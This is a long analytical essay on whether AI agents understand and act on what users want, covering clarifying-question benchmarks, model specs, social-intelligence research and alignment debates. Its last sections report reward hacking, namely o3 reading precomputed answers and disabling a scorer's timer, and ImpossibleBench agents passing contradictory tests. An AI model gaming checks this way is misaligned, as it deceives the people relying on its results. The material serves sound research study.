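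When an agent fails without asking a question, it can be hard to tell why it didn't ask. Sometimes the agent didn't notice that there was a choice to make, as when it booked a round trip on the dates the app had already filled in. At other times it noticed the choice and guessed. The smaller of the two Qwen models often considered asking in its written reasoning, then decided against it. Better detection of choices would help in the first case. In the second, the agent would need to judge better whether a question is worth asking, or simply be more willing to ask.

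### Training a system to ask

CLEAT, the training method that Huang and colleagues developed, aims at that judgement. It estimates what they call the residual query value,

$$g_\pi(h,z) = Q^\pi(h,z) - V^\pi(h).$$

$h$ is the conversation so far, $z$ is something the system might ask about, and $\pi$ is the system's current way of behaving. $Q$ is the average result if the system asks about $z$, and $V$ is the average result if it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking something else. The method estimates the difference by replaying the same conversation with the same hidden goal several times, sometimes asking and sometimes carrying on. A small separate model learns to predict the difference, and the main model learns from the result of each replay.

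Huang and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its score on a set of simulated travel-planning tasks rose from 26.7 to 63.7 per cent, while the best competing method reached 50.5. With the separate model switched off, the main model still scored 59.5, so most of the improvement was in the main model. When they guided the training by how much an answer would reveal about the user, instead of how much it would improve the result, scores on two of six test sets were lower than with no guidance. An agent trained that way could easily learn to ask about the airline even when the answer would not improve the result.

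The value in the equation depends on the system as well as the task. A system that ignores answers gains nothing by asking, and a system that gets better at reading calendars has less need to ask. A task therefore has no single correct number of questions, and a stronger model may be right to ask fewer than a weaker one. CLEAT's method is hard to apply outside a simulation, because a real manager cannot repeat a conversation several times without remembering the earlier ones.

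Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives evidence about asking in real use, from about 500,000 sessions with the company's programming agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some idea of its own uncertainty, but adds that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect the figures. Complex tasks also have more steps, and so more occasions to ask.

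Many of these stops had little to do with working out what the user wanted. Claude classified the reasons itself, and attributed 13 per cent of stops to a vague or incomplete request. In the largest group, 35 per cent, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, which might or might not settle what the task was. In another 12 per cent, it asked for passwords or other access.

### Developers' written rules

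Anthropic states in the same report that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. OpenAI covers the subject in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. The default in the first version was "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post on the blog thezvi, lists the February 2025 rule as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", and classes it as a guideline, which users and developers can override. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) goes further for agents that take actions, which should consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and ask accordingly. In its example of a misunderstanding, a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it.

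Anthropic's constitution for Claude discusses similar issues with less emphasis on particular actions. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask about genuine ambiguities but not to ask needless questions, and they generally favour good judgement over strict rules and decision procedures. On when to ask, OpenAI's agent guidance stresses how bad a mistake would be, while the constitution stresses how much doubt there is and how disruptive a question would be. Neither company quantifies these factors, so both leave the threshold to training and the model's judgement.

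The headings in these policy documents also hint that the companies treat asking more as conduct than as skill, though headings don't amount to a theory of intelligence. In its summary of the February 2025 version, OpenAI puts clarifying assumptions under "Seek the truth together" and basic standards of competence, such as factual accuracy and creativity, under a separate heading. The October version lists misunderstanding the task as a kind of "misaligned goals", separate from errors in carrying it out. Christiano, by contrast, would call an agent that honestly misunderstood its instructions aligned.

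### Ability or policy

Three equally able models could produce rates of 52, 23 and 0 per cent if their developers had trained them to weigh the burden of an interruption differently, so these figures don't necessarily rank the models by ability. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that its models should follow applicable instructions from developers and users, so a business that finds the questions annoying can presumably instruct the model to ask fewer.

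Prompting experiments support the explanation from policy. In DiscoBench, a reminder to watch for ambiguity, with no hint of where the ambiguities were, raised the average detection score of ten models from 45.3 to 64.9 per cent. Qwen3.6-Max rose from 16.0 to 51.8. According to Harding and Sharadin, a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under some test conditions. The scores with the reminder are therefore better evidence of what these models can do than the lower scores, which mostly show what they do unprompted.

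Policy does not explain everything, though. If the models had needed only encouragement, they would have asked the right questions once told to ask. Claude Sonnet 5 asked far more under instruction, but more than half of its requests were unnecessary, including some for information already in the user's history. No model in DiscoBench got above 76 per cent on detection even with the reminder. Telling a model to ask more makes it tolerate less doubt before asking, but does little to help it recognise when information is actually missing.

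A system's choice of questions is mainly evidence of its capability, whereas the number it asks is mainly evidence of its propensity to ask. To measure capability, a tester has to set the penalty for an interruption and tell the system what it is, because the penalty depends on the principal. If the penalty is 5 for one manager and 150 for another, and the assistant has to book something, it should ask the first manager which Portland they mean and book Portland, Maine, for the second without asking.

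## What happens to scores when part of a task is left unsaid

If the systems that do best with complete instructions also do best with incomplete ones, general ability would account for both, and a benchmark could specify every task fully without losing much. But if handling vague requests is a separate ability, that benchmark may rank systems in the wrong order for a manager who writes "Book me a flight to Portland". Researchers have begun to test this by removing part of the instructions from tasks that AI systems can already do and running the systems again.

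### Professional work with shorter instructions

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers the kind of paid work that the company's charter mentions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work. Other professionals compared the models' results with a human expert's without knowing which was which. On a published subset of 220 tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human expert 47.6 per cent of the time.

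Expert graders rated 89 per cent of GDPval tasks as well specified and only 8 per cent as underspecified. Each task had gone through at least three human reviews, and one reviewer had to confirm that someone else in the occupation could complete it from the context supplied. A manager's emails would probably be less well specified, because nobody checks them first. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real life it often takes effort to find out what to work on.

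A small experiment used prompts cut to an average of 42 per cent of their original length. The shorter prompts left out details such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with them, and struggled especially to work out the context.

When GPT-5 lost to human experts on the original tasks, the main reason was formatting errors, and the short prompts gave it less guidance on formatting. So its lower score with the short prompts doesn't show that it misunderstood what anyone wanted. A human professional working from the short prompts might also have done worse.

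### Seven versions of each task

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *AM-Bench*. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and finding a time for a meeting. One version is fully specified. In each of the other six, one kind of information is missing or ambiguous: the goal (what to produce), the context (which files, sources or tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do). Five models attempted every version in four harnesses, three times each, for a total of 20,160 runs.

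An automatic check recorded whether the agent finished the work described in the full version and whether it followed that version's rules. A run counted as a success only if the agent did both.

| Version | Finished the work | Kept the rules | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
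| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents mostly failed to finish when the task left the goal unclear. When it left the rules unclear, they finished about as often as before, but usually did something the full version of the task forbids.

Some of the lost marks have little to do with understanding people. In one task, the full version asks the agent to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal asks it to "Pick a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal names the file without asking for anything. The reference answer is still the number of lines. Neither an agent nor a human, however intelligent, could work out from the file's name alone that they should count its lines.

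The sensible response is to ask, but the agents' questions received no reply. Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped by replacing the score of every run that contained a question with the same agent's average score on the full version of the task. Success then rises from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent with a missing goal, and from 25.0 to 31.6 per cent with an ambiguous one. Missing goals become easier than ambiguous ones because agents ask much more often when they have no goal at all. The estimate is probably too high, since it assumes that the reply supplies everything and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start.

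The zero for missing constraints is the least informative figure in the table. In the meeting task, the full version forbids the agent to open protected profiles, and the tool descriptions warn that they expose private information. The version with missing constraints drops both and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this advice fails for breaking a rule nobody told it about. A careful professional might avoid files that looked private, but the new descriptions give no sign that these profiles are private.

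Runs also stopped after 300 seconds, but this limit makes little difference to the comparison between versions. If we leave out every run that reached it, success is 79.2 per cent on the full tasks and 13.2 per cent on those with a missing goal.

### Which models lead

The order of the models changed as well as the size of their scores:

| Model | Full tasks | Average of the six other versions | Succeeded in all three attempts (six other versions) |
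|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.8% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.0% | 24.8% | 11.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% | 8.5% |

The two GPT models led on the full tasks but came fourth and fifth when part of the task was missing or unclear. DeepSeek V4 Flash moved into first place, which is not very surprising because it was less than two points behind the leader on the full tasks. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also overtook both GPT models, which is more surprising because they had trailed them by 14 to 18 points there.

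The benchmark's limits don't explain the change in the models' order. Every model scored zero when constraints were missing, so that version can't have changed the order. Crediting the agents for their questions doesn't change the order either. The time limit mostly hurt the models that moved up. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time in 17.5 per cent of the underspecified runs and GLM-5.3 in 9.7 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent or less for the other three.

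The harness explains more. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same on the full tasks in the NanoBot and OpenClaw harnesses (83.3 and 84.7 per cent), but on the underspecified versions it scored 6.9 per cent in NanoBot and 24.3 per cent in OpenClaw. Without NanoBot, the models rank in the same order, but GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol are within about a point of one another, at 21.5, 21.0 and 20.4.

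DeepSeek V4 Flash's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol also depends on occasional successes. The lead is nearly eight points on average, but less than one point if a model has to succeed in all three attempts. An agent that interprets a vague request differently each time will sometimes choose the intended meaning. For Harding and Sharadin, a capability requires reliable success, and by that standard the two models are almost level.

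Different models also led on different kinds of gap. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 58.3 per cent of tasks with missing context, against 14.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks with ambiguous constraints, GPT-5.6 Sol led DeepSeek V4 Flash by 49.0 per cent to 38.5 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro did best when the goal was missing. These results suggest that handling unstated intent involves several abilities, or several habits, since we would expect the same models to be good at all three kinds of task if it were a single ability.

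In the published scores for the 20 combinations of model and harness, success on the tasks with complete instructions was almost useless for predicting average success on those with incomplete instructions. The correlation was only about 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. But most of the 20 had similar scores on the complete tasks, which makes any correlation hard to see. The relation could be stronger in a more varied group of systems.

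### When agents can get an answer

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, let agents put questions to a user simulator that knew the missing information. They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, which gave 285 incomplete versions. The results for 100 versions from MCP-Atlas, the benchmark of tasks with software tools, count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

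| Model | Complete instructions | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% |

The fall from 100 to below 50 largely results from how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that the first three models had solved, and made sure that agents had failed every trial on half of the incomplete versions. We therefore can't tell from the first column which of those three models is strongest, or whether removing information changed their order.

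On a second benchmark, which covers office work, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest with complete instructions and GPT-5.2 with incomplete ones. This change of leader means little, because the five models were within 4.4 points of each other on the incomplete versions, which came from only 13 original tasks. On the third, which covers programming faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with both complete instructions (96 per cent) and incomplete ones (79 per cent). When the models could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score did not improve, but GPT-5.2 rose from 69 to 91 per cent and overtook it.

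The first and third benchmarks rank models differently depending on whether the agent can get answers to its questions. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 was five points behind Gemini 3 Flash when agents couldn't ask questions and six points ahead when they could. Allowing questions changes the mix of skills being measured.

The mixture includes how willing a model is to interrupt. In some runs, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer. In others, they told it that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. With its abilities unchanged, the model earned 64.9 per cent of the available credit in the first case and 56.0 per cent in the second.

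They also found that vague wording can be harder to handle than a complete omission. An agent that reads "the file" may confidently pick the wrong one, but it may notice the gap if the task mentions no file at all. This fits the AM-Bench estimate, in which missing goals became easier than ambiguous ones once questions counted.

### Right when it acts, or just quicker to act

A wrong guess on a live computer system can be very expensive. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of model and harness on 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or undoing a release. Each task had 32 instructions, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how clearly they identified the target, and how much damage a mistake would do.

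How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it named the target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9 per cent of the cases where they acted. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one" where several objects fitted, the figure was 8.6 per cent. Making the action less clear lowered the success rate from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent. The size of the possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted or how often they were right.

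The tasks with vague targets are like the Portland problem without the calendar. Several objects fit the user's words, so the agent has to confirm which one the user means. A low success rate among agents that acted without confirming is good evidence that they should have held back, but not that they are bad at inference.

DeepSeek V4 in the harness OpenCode had the most correct results of the five, at 36.8 per cent of all runs, but also the most violations, at 46.3 per cent. A violation means acting on the wrong object or doing more than necessary. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code had 21.4 per cent correct and 27.0 per cent violations. DeepSeek's rank therefore depends on whether a tester counts successes or violations.

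These two systems were about equally accurate when they acted. DeepSeek acted in 83 per cent of runs and Haiku in Claude Code acted in 48 per cent, and each was right in 44 per cent of the runs where it acted. Four of the five combinations were right between 42 and 44 per cent of the times they acted, and the fifth was right 32 per cent of the time. Most of the difference in their scores therefore comes from how often they acted, which is a propensity. The equal accuracy also counts against Haiku, because a cautious agent that held back in the right cases should be right more often when it acts.

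Ji and colleagues describe capability and restraint as separate competencies. Their figures support a separation between accuracy and willingness to act, but they don't show that judging when to hold back is separate from general ability, since none of the systems was clearly good at that judgment. The models were also fairly small, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

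People often leave something out of the first message and supply it later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues simulated this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a user simulator reveal at most one per message. In one example, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will say three hours. Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour to melting, so he gains only 12 an hour, and the right answer is five hours.

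Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39 per cent when the instruction was given in pieces over several messages. Giving the same pieces together in one message preserved 95 per cent of the original performance, so splitting the text did little harm in itself. The models tended to guess missing details, give a full answer too soon and then stick to it. Repeating everything in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6 per cent, still below the 93.0 per cent it reached with the whole instruction from the start.

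Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team found a 33 per cent loss for models from GPT-5 onwards, though some lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks.

Laban and colleagues stress that strong models lose as much as weak ones. The losses are similar in proportion, so the strong models stay ahead, which makes this weaker evidence for a separate ability than it may sound. On the five kinds of task that every model attempted, the published average scores with whole and with split instructions have a correlation of about 0.98, and still about 0.8 among the 11 strongest models. The correlation in AM-Bench is only 0.07, and the narrow range there probably explains only part of the difference. By the end of the snowball conversation, a model has been given everything it needs, but many agents in AM-Bench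 never get the information, and their scores then depend on what they do without it.

Splitting the instructions also made the models much less dependable, which average scores don't show. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The models' best runs were only 16 per cent worse than with whole instructions, so they could usually still do the task, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled.

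### A century of argument about social intelligence

Psychologists have long disputed a similar question about people. In 1920 Edward Thorndike distinguished social intelligence, the ability to understand and manage other people, from the abilities to deal with ideas and with physical objects. He doubted that a standard test could measure social intelligence, because using it requires real people to respond to and time to adapt to them. An AM-Bench agent that asks a question and gets no answer has no person to respond to and no time to adapt.

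Psychologists at George Washington University produced a written test of social intelligence in the 1920s. Robert Thorndike and a colleague examined it in 1937 and concluded that it relied so heavily on understanding words that differences in verbal ability hid any differences in social intelligence. The same worry applies to language models, which might do well on a written story about Sally and Anne because they are good at reading.

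Researchers usually look for a separate ability with factor analysis, which examines how scores on many tests correlate across many people. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists attribute this to a general factor. If scores on some tests correlate more strongly with each other than the general factor can explain, those tests may share a narrower ability.

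In 2014 Carolyn MacCann and colleagues applied this method to emotional intelligence. They gave 688 college students tests of perceiving, understanding and managing emotions, along with tests of five established abilities such as reasoning and visual processing. One model that fitted the results adequately treated emotional intelligence as a broad ability on the same level as those five, with a loading of 0.80 on the general factor. The square of the loading gives the share of the differences that the general factor accounts for, which is 64 per cent here. So emotional intelligence looked like a recognisable ability that nevertheless goes closely with general intelligence. (A model with three separate emotional abilities also fitted adequately.)

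Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition of AGI on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. MacCann and colleagues suggested adding emotional intelligence to that theory. If psychologists accepted the suggestion, a definition based on the theory would have a reason to include a component about people.

Recognising that a face looks angry is very different from working out which Portland a manager means. The scoring also differs, because a manager can confirm the destination, but no one person can confirm the right answer to most questions on an emotional intelligence test. Psychologists therefore often score the test by comparing answers with what experts or most people say.

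### Ability profiles of AI systems

Factor analysis of this kind needs far more systems than the experiments above included. AM-Bench's five models come from three developers, and models from one developer probably share much of their training, so they are not even five independent cases.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, one that works for one system at a time. They gathered 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks and had two language models rate how heavily each question draws on various abilities, from 0 (not at all) to 5. They then estimated each system's level on eight dimensions, including social cognition, from the questions it got right. Across the six systems they profiled, levels varied more between dimensions than between model families.

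Their mathematical model shows how a separate ability could reverse a ranking. For each ability that a question requires, the system has a margin,

$$m_k = c_k - D_k,$$

where $c_k$ is the system's level of ability $k$ and $D_k$ is the level the question demands. Abilities that the question doesn't need drop out. The remaining margins combine into a chance of success, and a setting determines how far a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. At one extreme the weakest ability decides everything, so that, leaving out a constant,

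$$P = \sigma\big(\min_k m_k\big),$$

with $\sigma$ the same S-shaped curve as in the standard model of testing.

Suppose that a fully specified errand requires only planning, while a vague one also requires social cognition. System A has a margin of 3 in planning and −1 in social cognition, and system B has a margin of 1 in both. On the fully specified errand, A succeeds 95 per cent of the time and B 73 per cent. On the vague errand, B stays at 73 per cent but A drops to 27 per cent, because its better planning can't make up for misunderstanding the errand.

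AM-Bench found this pattern, but a difference in propensity could also produce it. If A understood people perfectly but stopped whenever a request was vague, it would score much the same on a test that gave it no reply. The GPT models left 60 to 64 per cent of AM-Bench's underspecified runs unfinished with time to spare, compared with 47 to 51 per cent for the other models. A run that ends without a result or a question could come from a model that misread the request or from one that declined to guess.

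Prunty and colleagues' work doesn't settle the matter either. They kept social cognition as a separate dimension because the benchmark questions that require it differ from those that require other abilities. MacCann's method instead tests whether those who are good at one ability tend to be good at another. The same systems could do well on both kinds of question even if the questions require different abilities. The social questions were also mostly fairly easy, with 92 per cent rated at level 1 or 2, and many came from collections of stories about what characters believe or feel.

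AM-Bench's changed rankings show that a test with complete instructions can't replace one without them, at least for systems of similar strength. They don't show whether what the complete instructions leave untested is an ability, a habit or a feature of the harness. If a loading of 0.80 held for AI systems too, a benchmark of fully specified tasks would still separate strong systems from weak ones quite well, as in Laban and colleagues' results. It would be much less useful for choosing between GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored less than two points apart on the full tasks.

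## Knowing what is wanted and acting on it

An agent that fails on a vague request may have misunderstood it, or it may have understood and done something else. The choice between the knowledge view and the conduct view matters only if the second case happens. If every sufficiently intelligent system served the intentions it understood, a test of understanding would also test conduct.

### The nanny and the genie

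In a familiar thought experiment, people tell an extremely powerful AI to maximise human happiness, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014) argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that the story contradicts itself. An AI that nobody could stop would have to reason very well, so it would know how its own reasoning can fail. For example, abstract words like "happiness" have imprecise meanings, and a search that runs out of time may stop at a bad answer. When its makers protest that they never meant a drip, the AI has strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong. If it carries on regardless, it is treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they aren't. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and thinks a machine built on it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

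Loosemore also blames Legg and Hutter for replacing the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" with one that lets the nanny count as brilliant. If a person seriously proposed the drip, most of us would question their sanity.

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had answered an earlier version of the argument with the slogan "The genie knows, but doesn't care." Bensinger agrees that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, perhaps better than they do. But what an agent does depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. In Bensinger's picture, programmers write the goals into a much simpler "seed" program, before it can understand anything. When the machine later learns that the code doesn't express what they wanted, it has no reason to change its goal unless the goal was already to do what they wanted.

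The dispute is over what the makers' protest is evidence of. Suppose an assistant's final goal is to book the cheapest ticket to any Portland, and the manager complains that Oregon was the wrong city. The assistant learns something about the manager, but the complaint gives it no reason to think it got the fares wrong. It could be as humble about its reasoning as Loosemore likes and still book Oregon next time. There is a contradiction only if its goal was to do what the manager meant, because then the complaint shows that it failed by its own standard. Loosemore therefore assumes the motive that his argument was supposed to establish.

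Bensinger's argument also has a weak premise, namely that somebody writes the goals in advance as a separate piece of code. Loosemore rejects that design in favour of "swarm relaxation", in which a system settles on an action by satisfying as many weak constraints as it can at once, so no single badly written goal can determine what it does. Language models are closer to this design than to Bensinger's seed program. They also learn English before developers train them to follow instructions, so Bensinger's objection that a seed program couldn't yet understand "do what I mean" doesn't apply to them.

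Loosemore adds that the roughly seven billion people alive are already swarm-relaxation minds. But people often understand exactly what someone wants and decline to do it, so they are poor evidence that understanding what someone wants leads to doing it.

Bensinger also treats getting a machine's values nearly right as little better than getting them badly wrong. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* disputes this for systems whose job is to follow instructions safely, arguing that they most need a motivation to reject options for "rogue behavior" and can tolerate much more error in their other motives. An assistant with strange tastes in airlines does little harm if it reliably refuses to spend the manager's money without permission.

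Only the logical point in Bensinger's case still holds, that a correct belief about what somebody wants does not by itself supply a motive to do it. The orthogonality thesis generalises this point. The indifferent genie is therefore possible, but how likely it is depends on how people build the machine.

### Asking the programmers first

Loosemore also proposes "checking code" that compares each plan with what the programmers say they intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, thought this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a similar case, in which a wish-granting device steers away from any future where its user presses a "Regret Button". A burning beam flattens the user before they can reach the button.

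In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult the programmers before acting would rewire them without consulting them. It would do so only if it ranked efficiency above all its other instructions, and a designer could easily rank efficiency lower.

Loosemore is right that a rule to ask first differs from a quantity to maximise, but the rule still leaves the machine free to choose how it asks. An assistant that wants to book the low fare can write "Shall I confirm Portland on Thursday at $140?", and a busy manager will say yes. The assistant has obeyed the rule while using its understanding of the manager to get the answer it wanted. The rule works best on an assistant that asks in order to learn what the manager wants, and wanting to learn this is already a large part of the motive the rule was meant to replace.

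### Trying to do what someone wants

On AXRP and elsewhere, Christiano has defined alignment as trying to do what the principal wants. This definition separates motive from success and doesn't predict how any machine will turn out. An assistant that buys apples for a principal who prefers oranges is still aligned if it was trying to get what the principal wanted, and the same is true of one that misjudges when to ask. Knowing more about the principal would make either assistant better at its job without making it more aligned.

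On this account, working out what the principal wants is part of competence rather than alignment. The knowledge view makes the same distinction, so someone who accepts Christiano's definition can count goal inference as part of intelligence without including alignment in the measure.

Scoring the motive itself would be much harder. Christiano concedes that it is unclear how to apply words like "trying" to an AI system. A system may not be trying to achieve the objective it was trained on, just as evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness without making it their aim. A tester would have to infer the motive from behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to machines as well as to managers. An assistant might book a trip to Oregon because it wants to serve the manager but plans badly, or because it wants the low fare and plans well.

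### Does a good judge of human values make a good agent?

When Bensinger wrote, no machine understood requests well enough to test the argument. By 2023 GPT-4 did, and Barnett (2023) asked in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* whether its abilities should make people more hopeful about alignment.

Barnett claims that MIRI's researchers expected two separate problems to be hard: specifying a function that rates how good an outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person would, and making an AI care about that function. Barnett does not say that they expected advanced AI to misunderstand people. As evidence that they worried about the first problem, Barnett cites a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI discussed the film *Fantasia*. In the film, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic"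 as fiction about AI goes, and said that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about.

Barnett argues that GPT-4 usually does what people intend instead of what they literally say, and gives sensible answers when they ask whether an outcome is good or bad. A system that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, but one that states them openly, so that people can consult its answers, comes close to being the function MIRI thought would be hard to write. Barnett concludes that the first problem is easier than MIRI had suggested, but does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

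Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that MIRI had always meant that the complexity of human wishes makes it harder to get them into an AI's preferences, not its predictions. He says he never expected predicting those wishes to be hard for a superintelligence. He compares progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might well need good bearings, though bad ones were never the reason nobody could build it.

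Another reply was that a program could also "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever answers what is good, yet nobody thinks telephones have solved part of the alignment problem. A defender of Barnett answered that the comparison fails because a stranger knows less than the AI and can't follow its reasoning, while a language model could be part of the AI and share everything it knows.

A more technical objection is that understanding the world better may not make training more likely to produce the right goal. Suppose training favours goals that take fewer bits to specify, given what the system already knows, and that each extra bit halves a goal's chances, as in Legg and Hutter's weighting. If serving people takes 30 bits to specify and some unwanted goal takes 20, the unwanted goal is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely. Better knowledge of the world might reduce these figures to 20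 and 10 bits. Both goals are now easier to specify, but the unwanted one is still 1,024 times as likely. Understanding helps only if it makes the right goal easier to specify *relative to* the wrong ones.

Barnett has the stronger case on the narrower question. A model that can assess whether a plan fits someone's intent is useful, and in 2010 Yudkowsky had praised another person's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach GPT-4's command of language so early. But Barnett was describing ordinary requests to a chatbot when he observed that GPT-4 generally does what people intend. Agents whose work is scored have since provided a harder test.

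### METR's cheating runs

METR, which evaluates AI systems, gives models long programming and research tasks and scores the results automatically. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes runs in which models got high scores by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned that. The program also disabled the scorer's timing mechanism, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

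METR then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten.

To see whether clearer instructions would help, METR added a sentence or more to another task and ran o3 20 times with each version. It counted how often the model's first response described a plan to cheat:

| What METR added to the task | Plans to cheat, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
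| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 |
| Please do not cheat | 16 |
| Please do not reward hack | 14 |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

Differences of two or three runs in 20 could easily be chance. But the table shows that cheating remained common even when the instructions explicitly ruled it out, so a missing requirement can't explain the cheating. This failure differs from those in AM-Bench, where agents broke rules nobody had told them about.

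The behaviour depended heavily on the task. METR found it in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of mainly software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. That implies a rate of about 30 per cent on RE-Bench, where o3 could see the whole scoring program. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

METR concludes that models like o3 understand what users want and seem misaligned with it. The evidence for understanding is good on some tasks and weaker on others, including some where o3 reliably said that its cheating *was* in line with the user's intentions. Even when a model says its cheating went against those intentions, this shows only that it could recognise the problem once asked. It may not have considered the user's intentions while writing the program. METR also says models may treat these tests as games in which finding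 a loophole is part of the challenge. The story about Alzheimer's research was meant to rule that out, but METR admits that o3 could probably tell it was contrived.

Models' written reasoning gives better evidence of what they had in mind at the time. With OpenAI's help, METR ran a classifier over the private reasoning behind 2,752 of its past queries to o3. Researchers then read the cases the classifier ranked highest and confirmed that the model was reasoning about how to cheat. Among human testers, who had money at stake, METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did, although people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

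The o3 runs show that a model can judge what is wanted and still not act on that judgement. They don't refute Barnett, who never said that a good judge would act on its own judgements.

### Tests that contradict the specification

Testers sometimes misjudge whether a clever solution was a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, avoids this problem by making honest success impossible. It starts from established programming benchmarks, in which a written specification describes what the code should do and a set of tests checks it. A language model then alters the tests so they conflict with the specification. In the "one-off" version, it changes the expected answer in a single test, so a function that should return 4 must return 5 to pass. In the "conflicting" version, it copies a test and gives the copy a different answer, so the same function must return both 4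 and 5. Any agent that passes has therefore departed from the specification, whatever reasons it gives.

The conflicting version gives clearer evidence that an agent knowingly departed from what the user wanted. With a one-off change, an agent might sincerely take the test as the better guide to what the user wants, since users write both tests and specifications and either could contain the mistake. But no sensible user wants the same function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input, so an agent that passes both tests, instead of honestly reporting the conflict, can't be following a reasonable reading of the request.

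*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a report for MIRI, compares the results with those of later studies. ImpossibleBench found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among Anthropic's Claude models. A study by the coding company Cursor found the same general pattern, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Another benchmark, SpecBench, found that more capable models cheated less. If cheating came from failing to understand the request, it should decline steadily as models improve, but these results don't show a steady decline.

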